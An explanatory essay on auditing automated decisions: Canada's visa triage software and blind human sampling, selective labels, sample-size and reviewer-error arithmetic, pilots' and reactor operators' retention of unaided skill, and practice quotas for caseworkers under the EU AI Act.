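An agency that looked only at agreement would prefer the second model in the right-hand column. It would rely on the same kind of check as the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot, which compared two positions calculated from the same instruments.

Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model to judge others. The judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself. It underestimated stronger models because it marked down correct answers to questions it had got wrong. An old model used to check a better new engine could therefore make the marking look worse when it had improved. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating the error rates for each pair of models against data with known answers, which for essays means human marks.

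These experiments do not settle how well a language model would check the Texas engine. None of them involved marking essays, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The engine is also a different type of program, so it may make different mistakes from a language model. But if both learned from the same markers, they would probably share the markers' habits.

A second model can still help in a system that keeps some human marking. If its scores differ from the engine's far more than they did last year, something has changed, and people can look at the disputed essays first. But people must still mark a random sample of the essays on which the two scores agree, as with the 10,000 benefit claims. A third model could not replace this human marking, because it would repeat most of the mistakes the first two share if it had learned the same patterns.

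## Canadian visa triage and random samples of human decisions

Canada's immigration department lets software approve part of some visitor visa applications. Like the Texas scoring engine, the software learned from past human decisions. During the pilot, officers also made their own decisions on a random sample of the approved applications, without knowing that the software had approved them.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using the software in 2018 for online applications from China and India. In January 2022, it updated both models and added a third for all other countries, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister.

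### How the software sorts applications

An applicant for a visitor visa must be admissible, which depends on matters such as security, crime and health. The applicant must also meet the eligibility requirements of the visa itself, which include whether they will leave Canada when the authorised stay ends. An officer has to predict this, and experienced officers can disagree.

Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada’s Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, describes how the pilot worked.

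1. Rules written by experienced officers picked out complex applications, such as those with signs of a criminal record or those that needed extra documents. These went straight to an officer.
2. A model sorted the remaining applications into three tiers.
3. In Tier 1, the simplest, the software approved eligibility without an officer. A typical case was a returning visitor with a good travel history.
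4. In Tiers 2 and 3, an officer decided eligibility.
5. An officer checked every applicant's admissibility and made the final decision.

IRCC still divides the work this way. The software cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, so its mistakes are either approving the eligibility of someone an officer should have refused or sending a simple application to a slower queue.

The model is a decision tree, which splits applications into smaller and smaller groups using one yes-or-no test at a time. The first test might be whether the applicant has visited Canada before, and the next whether another country has refused them a visa. (These examples are invented because IRCC keeps the real tests secret.) Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on documents released under Canada's access-to-information law, explains that the software tried millions of combinations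 of characteristics to find those that consistently went with approval or refusal, and that these became rules.

The model therefore learned to predict officers' decisions rather than visitors' behaviour. If an officer approved someone in 2016 who then overstayed, the training data would still record an approval. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* likewise describes routine cases as those an officer would be very likely to approve.

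### One approved application in ten

IRCC stresses that an officer makes the final decision on every visitor visa. But Nalbandian reports that officers handling Tier 1 applications had instructions not to revisit the software's approval of eligibility unless they came across information that affected it. An officer could therefore approve thousands of these applications without noticing that the software was finding too many applicants eligible.

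As a separate check for this, the pilot sent a random 10 per cent of Tier 1 applications to officers each day for blind review of both eligibility and admissibility. IRCC's target was for officers to agree with the software 99 per cent of the time, and according to Nalbandian, the model met it from its launch until 19 February 2020. She interviewed immigration staff for her paper but gives no source for either figure. Both also predate the models that IRCC has used since January 2022.

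IRCC has published much less about its checks since then. Its web page on automation says that staff routinely compare the tools' results with those of full human reviews, but gives no numbers. The 2026 briefing describes all three visitor visa models without giving sample sizes or error rates.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making also requires federal agencies to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire about a system's risks and safeguards. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analyses the assessment for visitor visas, which puts the system at level 2 on a scale of 1 to 4. The assessment mentions bias testing, audit trails and records of overridden decisions, but repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public. It also states that officers do not see the software's analysis or know its rules. None of these accounts establishes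 whether IRCC still sends a random sample to officers for blind review, how large any sample is now, or how often officers disagree with the software.

IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), which covers a separate system for work permits, lists the Directive's specific requirements for level 2. They include an expert review, a public notice and an explanation for anyone refused, but not a blind sample. The Directive also has general requirements for quality assurance, which an agency could apparently meet with a sample it chose itself.

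In the work permit assessment, IRCC describes an ongoing comparison of officers' eligibility decisions with the software's. It claims this "ensures that biases have not been introduced by the tools", but does not give the number of cases or the result. Officers who process work permits receive a spreadsheet showing how the software sorted each application, and IRCC relies on training to stop this from influencing them. If the officers in the comparison also see how the software sorted each application, their agreement with it may partly reflect automation bias.

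Canada's National Research Council reviewed the visitor visa model's method in 2018 and praised it. The review accompanies IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), where the department notes that the review does not cover everything in the later Directive. Nalbandian objects that the council is a government body. The review came before the launch, so the council could not measure how often the software made mistakes in use.

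IRCC keeps its rules secret to prevent fraud, which is reasonable because applicants who knew the rules could tailor their answers to them. But the risk of fraud does not justify withholding the results of the checks. Knowing that officers had disagreed with, say, 40 of 4,000 approvals would not help anyone obtain a visa.

### Refused applicants and blocked payments

According to Nalbandian, IRCC tracks adverse behaviour by people it has admitted, which can reveal wrong approvals. It can't check refusals the same way, because someone who is refused a visa doesn't enter Canada, so nobody learns whether they would have left on time.

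Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call this the selective labels problem in a paper of that name. One of their examples is bail. A court can see whether the defendants it releases return for trial, but not whether those it keeps in jail would have returned.

Suppose officers approve 800 of 1,000 applicants, and 16 of the 800 overstay. The other 784 approvals were right. If a refusal is right only when the applicant would have overstayed, anything from none to all of the 200 refusals were right. The officers' overall accuracy could be anywhere from 78.4 to 98.4 per cent, and the outcomes cannot narrow that range. A department that looked only at overstays could also improve its figures by refusing everyone except the safest applicants.

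Selective labels can also distort the search for fraud. IRCC has another tool that looks for patterns in cases where officers have confirmed fraud, and uses those patterns to select new applications for further verification. If officers mostly verify the applications it selects, they will keep finding the kinds of fraud they already know about. Also verifying a few randomly chosen applications would give them a chance to find other kinds.

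Companies that screen card payments face the same problem, because they can't tell whether a payment they blocked was fraudulent. Some let a small random share of suspect payments through and see which ones cardholders dispute. Suppose a company's model would block 50,000 payments a month, and the company lets 1,000 of them through at random. If 300 turn out to be fraudulent, about 70 per cent of the suspect payments, or 35,000 a month, are legitimate. At $80 a payment, the 300 fraudulent ones cost the company $24,000.

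IRCC could not easily do the same. Canadian law requires an officer to be satisfied that a visitor will leave on time and meets the other conditions, so admitting refused applicants at random would probably be unlawful. Wrongly admitting someone can also do more harm than approving a fraudulent card payment.

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method that relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others, so it does not involve approving anyone at random. For example, among officers who receive similar applications, the most lenient might approve 90 per cent and a stricter one 70 per cent.

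1. Take the applicants whom the lenient officer approved, whose later behaviour is known.
2. Have the model rank them by risk, and remove the riskiest until only 70 per cent of the lenient officer's original applicants remain.
3. Compare the overstays in this group with those among the strict officer's approvals.

If the model's group has fewer overstays, the model chooses better than the strict officer at the same approval rate. The method gives no information about the 10 per cent whom even the lenient officer refused. It also requires officers to receive comparable cases, but IRCC assigns applications by complexity and expertise. The comparison might still work within a single tier if its officers received applications at random.

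A second officer can also blindly re-decide refused applications without anyone having to issue a visa. This would show whether another officer would have approved the applicant on the same evidence, though not whether the applicant would have left Canada. The sample Nalbandian describes covered only the software's approvals, so it could not test officers' refusals.

It is hard for refused applicants to find errors themselves. They can apply again or go to the Federal Court, but refusal letters often give only general grounds. Das and colleagues studied Reddit discussions in which applicants compared their finances, jobs and family ties to guess what officers wanted. One person described a friend who had about four hours between flights in Canada and had reported having C$1,500 for the stop. An officer refused him a transit visa, citing insufficient finances for the trip. This account is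 unverified. The officer may have had other reasons, but neither the friend nor the people advising him could tell whether he did.

### How many applications to check

The number of applications to check depends on how precise the answer needs to be. Let *p* be the expected error rate and *E* the acceptable margin either side of it. For 95 per cent confidence, the sample size is:

- *n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *E*²

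Estimating an error rate of about 2 per cent to within half a percentage point (*p* = 0.02, *E* = 0.005) requires about 3,012 applications. At an assumed 15 minutes each, they would take one officer 753 hours, or about 20 weeks of work.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of applications, provided that total is much larger than the sample. About 3,000 checks are enough for 100,000 approvals or for a million. Checking a fixed share, such as 10 per cent, is therefore wasteful in a very large programme and may yield too small a sample in a small one.

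Daily results are also much less reliable than yearly ones. Suppose officers check 50 applications a day and disagree with the software on 1 per cent of them in the long run. On about four days in ten, they will disagree on at least one application, which lowers that day's agreement rate to 98 per cent or less. If the long-run disagreement rate tripled to 3 per cent, they would still find no disagreements on more than one day in five. IRCC would have to combine several weeks' results before concluding that the software had changed.

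A programme can contain many errors even if a random sample finds none. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 checks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A sample of 300 with no errors therefore puts the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the error rate at about 1 per cent. In a programme with 100,000 approvals, that rate would mean about 1,000 wrong ones.

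Random samples are worst at finding rare faults. If a fault affects 1 application in 5,000, the chance that it appears at all in 3,000 checks is:

- 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 45 per cent

Raising the chance to 95 per cent would take about 15,000 checks. If the fault appeared only once, officers might think it was an isolated mistake.

Rare faults are much easier to find if they are concentrated in one group. Suppose a certain type of passport accounts for 1 application in 500, and the software mishandles one in ten of these. The fault again affects 1 in 5,000 applications overall, but a random sample of 30 applications with that type of passport would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mishandled application. But someone first has to suspect the group, perhaps because of a complaint or a programmer's test.

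### When the reviewers make mistakes

These calculations assume that the officer who decides the application again is always right. With real reviewers, the error rate that a review programme measures also depends on their detection and false-alarm rates:

- measured error = detection rate × true error + false-alarm rate × (1 − true error)

Suppose 5 per cent of the software's decisions are wrong, and the reviewers identify 70 per cent of those but also mark 5 per cent of the correct decisions as errors. They would report an error rate of 0.70 × 5 + 0.05 × 95 = 8.25 per cent.

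Some years later, the reviewers have lost skill and identify only 50 per cent of the errors. The software and the false-alarm rate have not changed. The measured error is now 0.50 × 5 + 0.05 × 95 = 7.25 per cent. Their managers would see an improvement of one percentage point and might decide that the software needed less checking.

In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, the reviewer also raised more false alarms because they had lost skill, so reported errors rose instead. A rise or fall in reported errors therefore doesn't reliably show whether the software or the reviewers have changed.

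By the same formula, 99 per cent agreement establishes little about the true error rate. Even if the officers in IRCC's sample never wrongly rejected a good application, so that all of the 1 per cent they disputed were real errors, the true error rate would still depend on the share of wrong approvals they detected.

| Share of wrong approvals that officers detected | True error rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
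| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |

A low detection rate is plausible because the model put applications in Tier 1 for resembling ones that officers had approved. The officers and the software may therefore make the same errors, such as accepting a new kind of forged bank statement.

High agreement is also less impressive when nearly everyone gets a visa. According to Das and colleagues, the National Research Council's review described refusals as a relatively small share of the training data. If officers would approve 97 per cent of these applications, software that approved them at random would reach 97 per cent agreement. The 99 per cent agreement figure therefore needs the same kind of correction for chance as the essay scores.

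### Test cases with known answers

To tell a change in the software from a change in the reviewers, an agency can mix test applications with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work. It might create 400 applications presented as approved by the software, 200 of which should have been rejected. The share of those 200 that reviewers reject is their detection rate, and the share of the other 200 that they reject is their false-alarm rate.

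If the agency had done this in the example, its results would look like this.

| | Before the loss of skill | After the loss of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error on real applications | 8.25% | 7.25% |
| Wrong test approvals detected | 140 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Correct test approvals marked as wrong | 10 of 200 | 10 of 200 |

The fall from 140 to 100 is much too large to be chance, so the agency would know that its reviewers had become worse. With only 20 wrong approvals in the test, a fall from 14 to 10 could easily be chance.

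The agency can also use the test results to correct the measured error:

- true error = (measured error − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the new detection rate, this gives (7.25 − 5) ÷ (50 − 5), or 5 per cent, so the software has not improved. If the agency kept using the old detection rate of 70 per cent, it would get 3.5 per cent.

However, the correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If reviewers wrongly mark 10 of 200 correct test applications, their long-run rate could easily be 3 or 8 per cent instead of 5. The formula gives a true error of 9 per cent if that rate is 3 per cent, and an impossible negative number if it is 8 per cent. Two hundred applications are enough to notice a large change in the reviewers, but far too few to correct the estimate reliably.

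The agency could have a panel of experts re-examine the applications that reviewers mark as wrongly decided, which would be cheaper than writing thousands more tests. In a sample of 3,000, the less skilled reviewers would mark about 218. If the panel is always right, it will confirm 75 of them, or 2.5 per cent of the sample. The test cases show that the reviewers detect only half of all errors, so the true error rate is about 5 per cent, give or take 1.3 points. This method works only while the agency still has a few people whose judgement it can trust.

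Good test cases are easiest to create when the answer depends on facts or written rules, such as when the balances in a bank statement don't add up or a child travelling alone has no consent letter. But no one can know whether an invented applicant would leave Canada. For judgments like this, the agency could take old applications on which several experienced officers had independently agreed, and give them to reviewers every year. Any change in the results would show that the reviewers' standards had changed, but not whether the old standards were right.

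The test cases also have to look real. If reviewers recognise them, they may take more care than usual, which would make the measured detection rate too high. An invented applicant needs a believable travel history and records in the same case system as real applicants.

### Delay, unequal treatment and old bias

Applicants in the sample may have to wait longer. IRCC (2022) reported that its software allowed officers to assess routine applications 87 per cent faster, and an applicant whose case goes to full review loses much of that benefit. IRCC could reduce the delay by putting sampled applications at the front of the officers' queue, or avoid it by issuing the visa first and conducting the blind review afterwards. An officer who then found a serious mistake might be too late to stop the person from travelling, but the review would still measure the error rate.

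Random selection also treats similar people differently. If the officer's decision stands, about one in 100 sampled applicants loses an approval they would otherwise have had, or about 100 people in a sample of 10,000. Applicants who are rightly refused lose only an approval they should not have received, but anyone wrongly refused is harmed for the sake of the check. A second officer could review these refusals before IRCC sends the letters.

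Having people decide a random sample of cases costs little compared with discovering a fault late. Michigan's agency had to re-decide more than 60,000 cases after its scandal, about 20 times as many as a sample of 3,012. But the cost of sampling recurs, and an agency must also keep its reviewers in practice.

A more serious objection is that reviewers may reproduce old bias. Suppose officers had been too suspicious of young, unmarried applicants for years. A model trained on their decisions would put few of these applicants in Tier 1. Most would wait in the slower tiers for officers who might share the suspicion. Officers reviewing the Tier 1 sample would agree with nearly every approval, because the people whom the software had treated unfairly would not be in the sample.

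Sampling applications from all three tiers, including refusals, would help only if some reviewers did not share the bias. The agency could test for the bias directly by giving one group of randomly chosen officers an invented application from a single person, and another group the same application from a married person. If the first group approved it less often, marital status would be the cause. The agency would still have to decide whether the difference reflected prejudice, because family ties can be relevant to whether someone will return home.

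Retraining could make an old bias harder to remove. The National Research Council endorsed updating the model every three months. If IRCC trains new versions on recent approvals, the software will have made some of the eligibility decisions in the data. A new version could then learn the old one's mistakes as if they were officers' decisions. For Tier 1, the blind sample may be the only recent source of independent eligibility decisions by officers, so IRCC would need to record those decisions separately from the software's approvals.

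## How pilots and reactor operators keep their unaided skill

A blind sample of visa applications is useful only while officers can still decide applications without the software. Airlines and nuclear power plants have a similar problem, because their staff mostly supervise automatic systems but must be able to take over. American regulators therefore require pilots and reactor operators to practice a minimum amount, and researchers have tested what airline pilots can still do with the automation off.

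### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of 17,844 hours' flying experience. The pilots had spent about three-quarters of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. Each pilot spent about five hours on the experiment, flying a NASA simulator while the researchers switched different systems on and off.

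The study compared control skills, which are reading the instruments and handling the controls, with thinking skills, which include knowing where the aircraft is, what to do next and whether an instrument is wrong. An experiment from 1971 had suggested that the two kinds of skill fade at different rates. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots had largely kept their control skills, but their thinking skills had declined significantly.

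Casner and colleagues found something similar. Only 2 of their 16 pilots ever practised flying without either the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. When the pilots approached the airport area with both off, they strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases and more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 7. With the autopilot on, the figures were 1 and 4, and the differences were not statistically significant.

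The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by ground radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. All of them had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio to a beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
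| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Almost all of the pilots could still work the radio equipment. Most of their errors came from losing track of where they were in the procedure. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

The researchers also fed the pilots false instrument readings, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of them. When one altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, which were correct. Twelve pilots, including all 5 who made no comparison, followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall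 warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

Pilots whose regular training had included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost. Three of them said they had never had much training in puzzling readings. The researchers also judged the two kinds of skill by different standards, so the error counts are not directly comparable. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* when they call aviation the "best-established template" for what automation does to unaided skill. Sixteen pilots is a small sample for that claim, although the 1971 experiment supports it.

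Casner and colleagues think the pilots who kept following what the computer was doing also kept their thinking skills. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots what was on their minds. Those who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). With only 16 pilots, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. People who concentrate well may also have been better navigators from the start.

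### Sixteen landings a month or three

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 pilots from a European airline to study how control skills depend on recent practice. The airline chose the pilots at random, which avoided a sample of confident volunteers. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a later paper on the same pilots, describes the four groups.

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Years since flight school | Landings in the past 30 days |
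|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 6 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 18 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 24 | 3.5 |

In a simulator, each pilot approached Munich in gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet. Eight minutes before touchdown, the autopilot and flight director were not working, so the pilot had to follow the airport's guidance signals by hand. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than total flying hours or time since flight school. Comparing short-haul captains with long-haul first officers helps to separate these explanations, because the captains had left flight school about six years earlier but had made seven times as many recent landings.

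Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, probably including many of the same people. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers exceeded the limits that pilots must stay within to keep their licences. Chance could plausibly explain a difference between such small counts, but it is very unlikely to explain why the captains' typical deviation was more than twice as large as the first officers', both sideways and vertically.

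The aircraft could explain part of the difference between long-haul and short-haul pilots. The long-haul pilots flew a simulated Airbus A340, which is over four times heavier than the short-haul pilots' A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the researchers expected pilots to fly both with similar precision, but they could not separate the effect of the aircraft from that of practice. A stronger study would move randomly chosen long-haul pilots to short-haul routes and retest them on the same aircraft.

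These results conflict less with the Boeing study than they seem to, because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, while the Airbus studies measured every small deviation. Long-haul pilots may well have become less precise but stayed good enough to land safely, since 20 of the 27 captains were within the licensing limits.

Pilots may not notice that their skills have declined. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots performed five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but they performed all five below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate. An agency that asks its reviewers whether they could still decide claims unaided may get equally confident answers.

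### Three landings or seven shifts

Under eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, a US federal regulation, airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. Takeoffs and landings in an approved simulator count. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, pilots who fall short must requalify under an examiner, in exercises that include an engine failure during takeoff and an approach in the lowest permitted visibility.

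Three landings is a low minimum. The long-haul first officers in the Airbus study made 2.4 a month, or about seven in 90 days. That is more than twice what the American rule requires, yet long-haul pilots still flew less accurately. The rule also counts only takeoffs and landings, but the pilots in the Boeing study had much more trouble with navigation and faulty instruments.

The rules for American reactor operators, which Gan and Gan summarise, are more demanding:

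- **Practice:** An operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each quarter.
- **Return:** An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming.
- **Testing:** Every operator must pass an operating test each year.
- **Rare events:** Operators must practise specified abnormal events annually, on a simulator where necessary.

The shifts come to 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about a ninth of a full-time job. An operator who spends them watching automatic controllers may get little practice in manual control, so the tests and abnormal events are an important part of the rules.

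In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged rather than required airlines to include more hand-flying in training and ordinary flights, because pilots were making more handling errors. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General examined the results at the request of Congress in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). It cited an FAA estimate that pilots use automation for 90 per cent of their time in flight.

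Gan and Gan report that, according to the auditors, the FAA could not easily determine how often pilots flew manually. It also lacked an adequate process for assessing their manual flying or their monitoring of the automation, according to AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016). The audit drew on interviews with managers at nine of 81 airlines, according to Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016), so it assessed what the FAA knew, not pilots' skill. The FAA could not tell whether its advice had changed anything because it had no count of how much pilots practised.

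### Detection and false alarms

To decide how much practice is enough, an organisation needs a measure of the skill it wants to preserve. Gan and Gan use signal-detection theory, a standard method for analysing how well people tell two things apart. Imagine that a reviewer gives every decision a score for how suspicious it looks, and marks those above some threshold as errors. Wrong decisions get higher scores on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is known as *d'* ("d-prime"). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve of the same width, then:

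- detection rate = Φ(*d'* + Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A reviewer with a *d'* of 0 cannot tell errors from correct work, so the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate.

A reviewer with a *d'* of about 0.856 who wrongly marks 5 per cent of correct decisions detects 21.5 per cent of errors, since Φ⁻¹(0.05) + *d'* = −1.645 + 0.856 = −0.789, and Φ(−0.789) = 0.215. If she lowers her threshold until she wrongly marks 20 per cent of correct decisions, she detects 50.6 per cent of errors, more than double her earlier rate, with no increase in skill. In this case Φ⁻¹(0.20) + *d'* = −0.842 + 0.856 = 0.014, and Φ(0.014) = 0.506.

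Detecting more errors can add a lot of work. Among 10,000 claims with 300 errors, she would find about 65 errors and raise 485 false alarms at the first threshold, compared with about 152 errors and 1,940 false alarms at the second. That is about 17 more false alarms for each additional error found, and someone has to investigate them all. An office might accept the extra work for a few weeks while its usual checks are down, but probably not for years.

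### Why a better checker can mean less skilled staff

Gan and Gan's model concerns an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. If staff and checker provide independent evidence, the squares of their *d'* values add up:

- combined *d'*² = staff *d'*² + checker *d'*²

Improving the staff's skill adds less to detection when the checker is better. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, training that raised the staff's *d'*² from 0.73 to 1.73 would raise combined detection from 53 to 64 per cent with the weakest checker in the paper (*d'*² of 2.25), but only from 99.3 to 99.5 per cent with the best (*d'*² of 16). With no checker working, the same training would raise detection from 21 to 37 per cent.

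Practice costs money because staff work more slowly without the automation. An organisation that weighs this cost against the expected benefit will pay for less practice if its checker is very good. Gan and Gan calculated what three hypothetical organisations would do. The table shows each organisation's detection rate when the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection 10 periods later |
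|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These are all outputs of a model, not measurements. Gan and Gan chose the costs of practice and training. They also assumed that staff lose 15 per cent of their skill in each period, which has no fixed length, and that the checker is unavailable 20 per cent of the time.

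The accountants' managers let skills decline without noticing, whereas the managers in this model foresee the loss and accept it. They have a good reason, because the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors averaged over working periods and interruptions, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0 per cent. During interruptions alone, the organisation with the best checker misses more, at 41.3 per cent against 23.0 per cent. A rule that staff must always be able to detect at least half of all errors unaided would add nothing to the costs of the first two organisations, but about 15 per cent to those of the third.

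The managers' choice also depends on whom the errors harm. If the organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30 per cent of the harm, it keeps so little skill that its staff detect 23 per cent of errors when the checker fails, instead of 50 per cent. A benefits agency may be in this position, because claimants bear most of the harm from a wrongly refused claim.

Some of the model's assumptions fit decision systems poorly. A reviewer who relies on the same database as the checker does not provide independent evidence, so the *d'*² values would not simply add up. Some tools also make expertise more valuable, such as by displaying evidence that only an expert can interpret. The model also assumes that staff know when the checker has stopped, but Michigan's fraud software kept running while it made its mistakes, so staff would have had no warning to stop relying on it. Gan and Gan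 suggest testing the checker separately on new cases, which could reveal such a fault if someone independently establishes the right answers.

They also propose an experiment to test the main prediction. An organisation would introduce a checker to its teams in random order and regularly test each team without it. If the teams that had used it longest did not perform worse, or if inexpensive training prevented a decline, there would be less reason to worry about the effect in that kind of work.

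### Skill that lasts until new training counts

Retraining staff after a checker fails does not help with the cases they have to decide in the meantime. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organisation must have in reserve. Let *K* be the skill it needs to meet its detection target, *q* the share of skill that survives each period, and *L* the number of periods before new training first counts. If no other training is already under way, then:

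- skill needed when the checker fails = *K* ÷ *q*^(*L* − 1)

In the example, *K* is 1, 90 per cent of skill survives each period, and training counts from the fourth period after the failure. The answer is 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372.

| Periods since the failure | Starting with 1 | Starting with 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

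The exponent is three because existing skill must cover the period of the failure and the next three periods, and it declines three times in that span. Dividing by 0.9 a fourth time would give 1.524, which is more than needed because new training is available by then.

Skill here means the part of *d'*² that comes from training. In Gan and Gan's illustration, untrained people already have a *d'*² of 0.25. For staff to detect half of all errors throughout the four periods, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, they must be able to detect about 60 per cent on the first day.

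The reserve can be smaller if trainees are about to qualify, if staff regain skill by working unaided during the failure, or if outside experts can arrive sooner. It may be unnecessary if the organisation can safely stop making decisions. A pilot cannot do that in mid-air, but a benefits office can delay refusals for a month and keep paying people in the meantime.

### Competent overseers in the EU AI Act

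The European Union's AI Act has some similar requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. As Gan and Gan explain, Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Neither article requires a minimum amount of practice or specifies how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work. Nor does either specify how anyone should check that overseers could manage without it. An agency could appoint experienced caseworkers as overseers and still have them in the role ten years later, even if they had not decided a claim unaided since their appointment. It might then be hard to argue that they were still competent, but the Act sets no quota or test to settle this.

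These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between taking over when a system fails and detecting its errors while it runs. Pilots and reactor operators need to do both, but the practice rules mainly prepare them to take over. A caseworker who reviews automated decisions mostly has to detect errors, and a person can be good at one without being good at the other.

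### Practice quotas for caseworkers

Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules for reviewers, who would do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take regular tests on cases with established answers, and return under supervision if they fell short. The minimum would depend on the detection target instead of being a fixed number of hours.

Caseworkers can practise on old files, much as pilots practise in flight simulators. A caseworker can decide a closed claim without risk to anyone, and several people can decide the same one. However, the file contains only the evidence somebody thought to collect. In Michigan, the essential step was to ask for weekly wage records, which were missing from many files. A caseworker who practises only on complete files will not learn to do that. Caseworkers should therefore do some of their practice on live claims, with the power to contact claimants and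 employers.

Changes in the law are a harder problem. An aircraft responds to its controls much as it did ten years ago, while a benefit rule may change every year. Suppose the legislature raises the earnings threshold for the invented benefit, which pays 600 a month minus half of any earnings above 200, to 250. Someone who earns 500 should now receive 475 instead of 450. If nobody updates the software, it will still pay 450, and a caseworker who has practised on old files will approve it. If somebody does update the software, the same caseworker may mark the correct payment of 475 as an error.

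After each change, an expert therefore has to work out new answers to the practice cases. The accounting firm had relied on one employee for this kind of knowledge, who then resigned, so an agency would need at least two or three such experts.

A quota based only on hours could also miss the difficult cases. A caseworker who spent 56 hours a quarter on claims, as a reactor operator does on shift, would handle about 75 at 45 minutes each. If one claim in 200 involved self-employment abroad, the caseworker would see about three of them every two years. The agency would have to add rare types of claim deliberately, as reactor operators practise specified abnormal events.

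Caseworkers also need to know whether they were right. A pilot who drifts off course can see it on the instruments, but a caseworker who misreads a rule gets no such signal and may repeat the mistake in every practice claim. Someone would have to compare the answers and discuss the differences with the caseworkers.

Unlike an airline, an agency can also use practice to produce a human benchmark, by having caseworkers decide randomly chosen live claims without seeing the system's answers. Twenty caseworkers who each decided 75 claims a quarter would make 6,000 decisions a year, about twice the number needed to estimate a 2 per cent error rate to within half a percentage point. The work would take about 4,500 hours, roughly what two or three full-time employees work in a year.

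Unaided practice should be easier to count than it was for the FAA, because a case-management system can record who decided each claim and what they had seen beforehand. But the count is only useful if the records are reliable, and Michigan's software labelled some cases as automated even though employees had worked on them.

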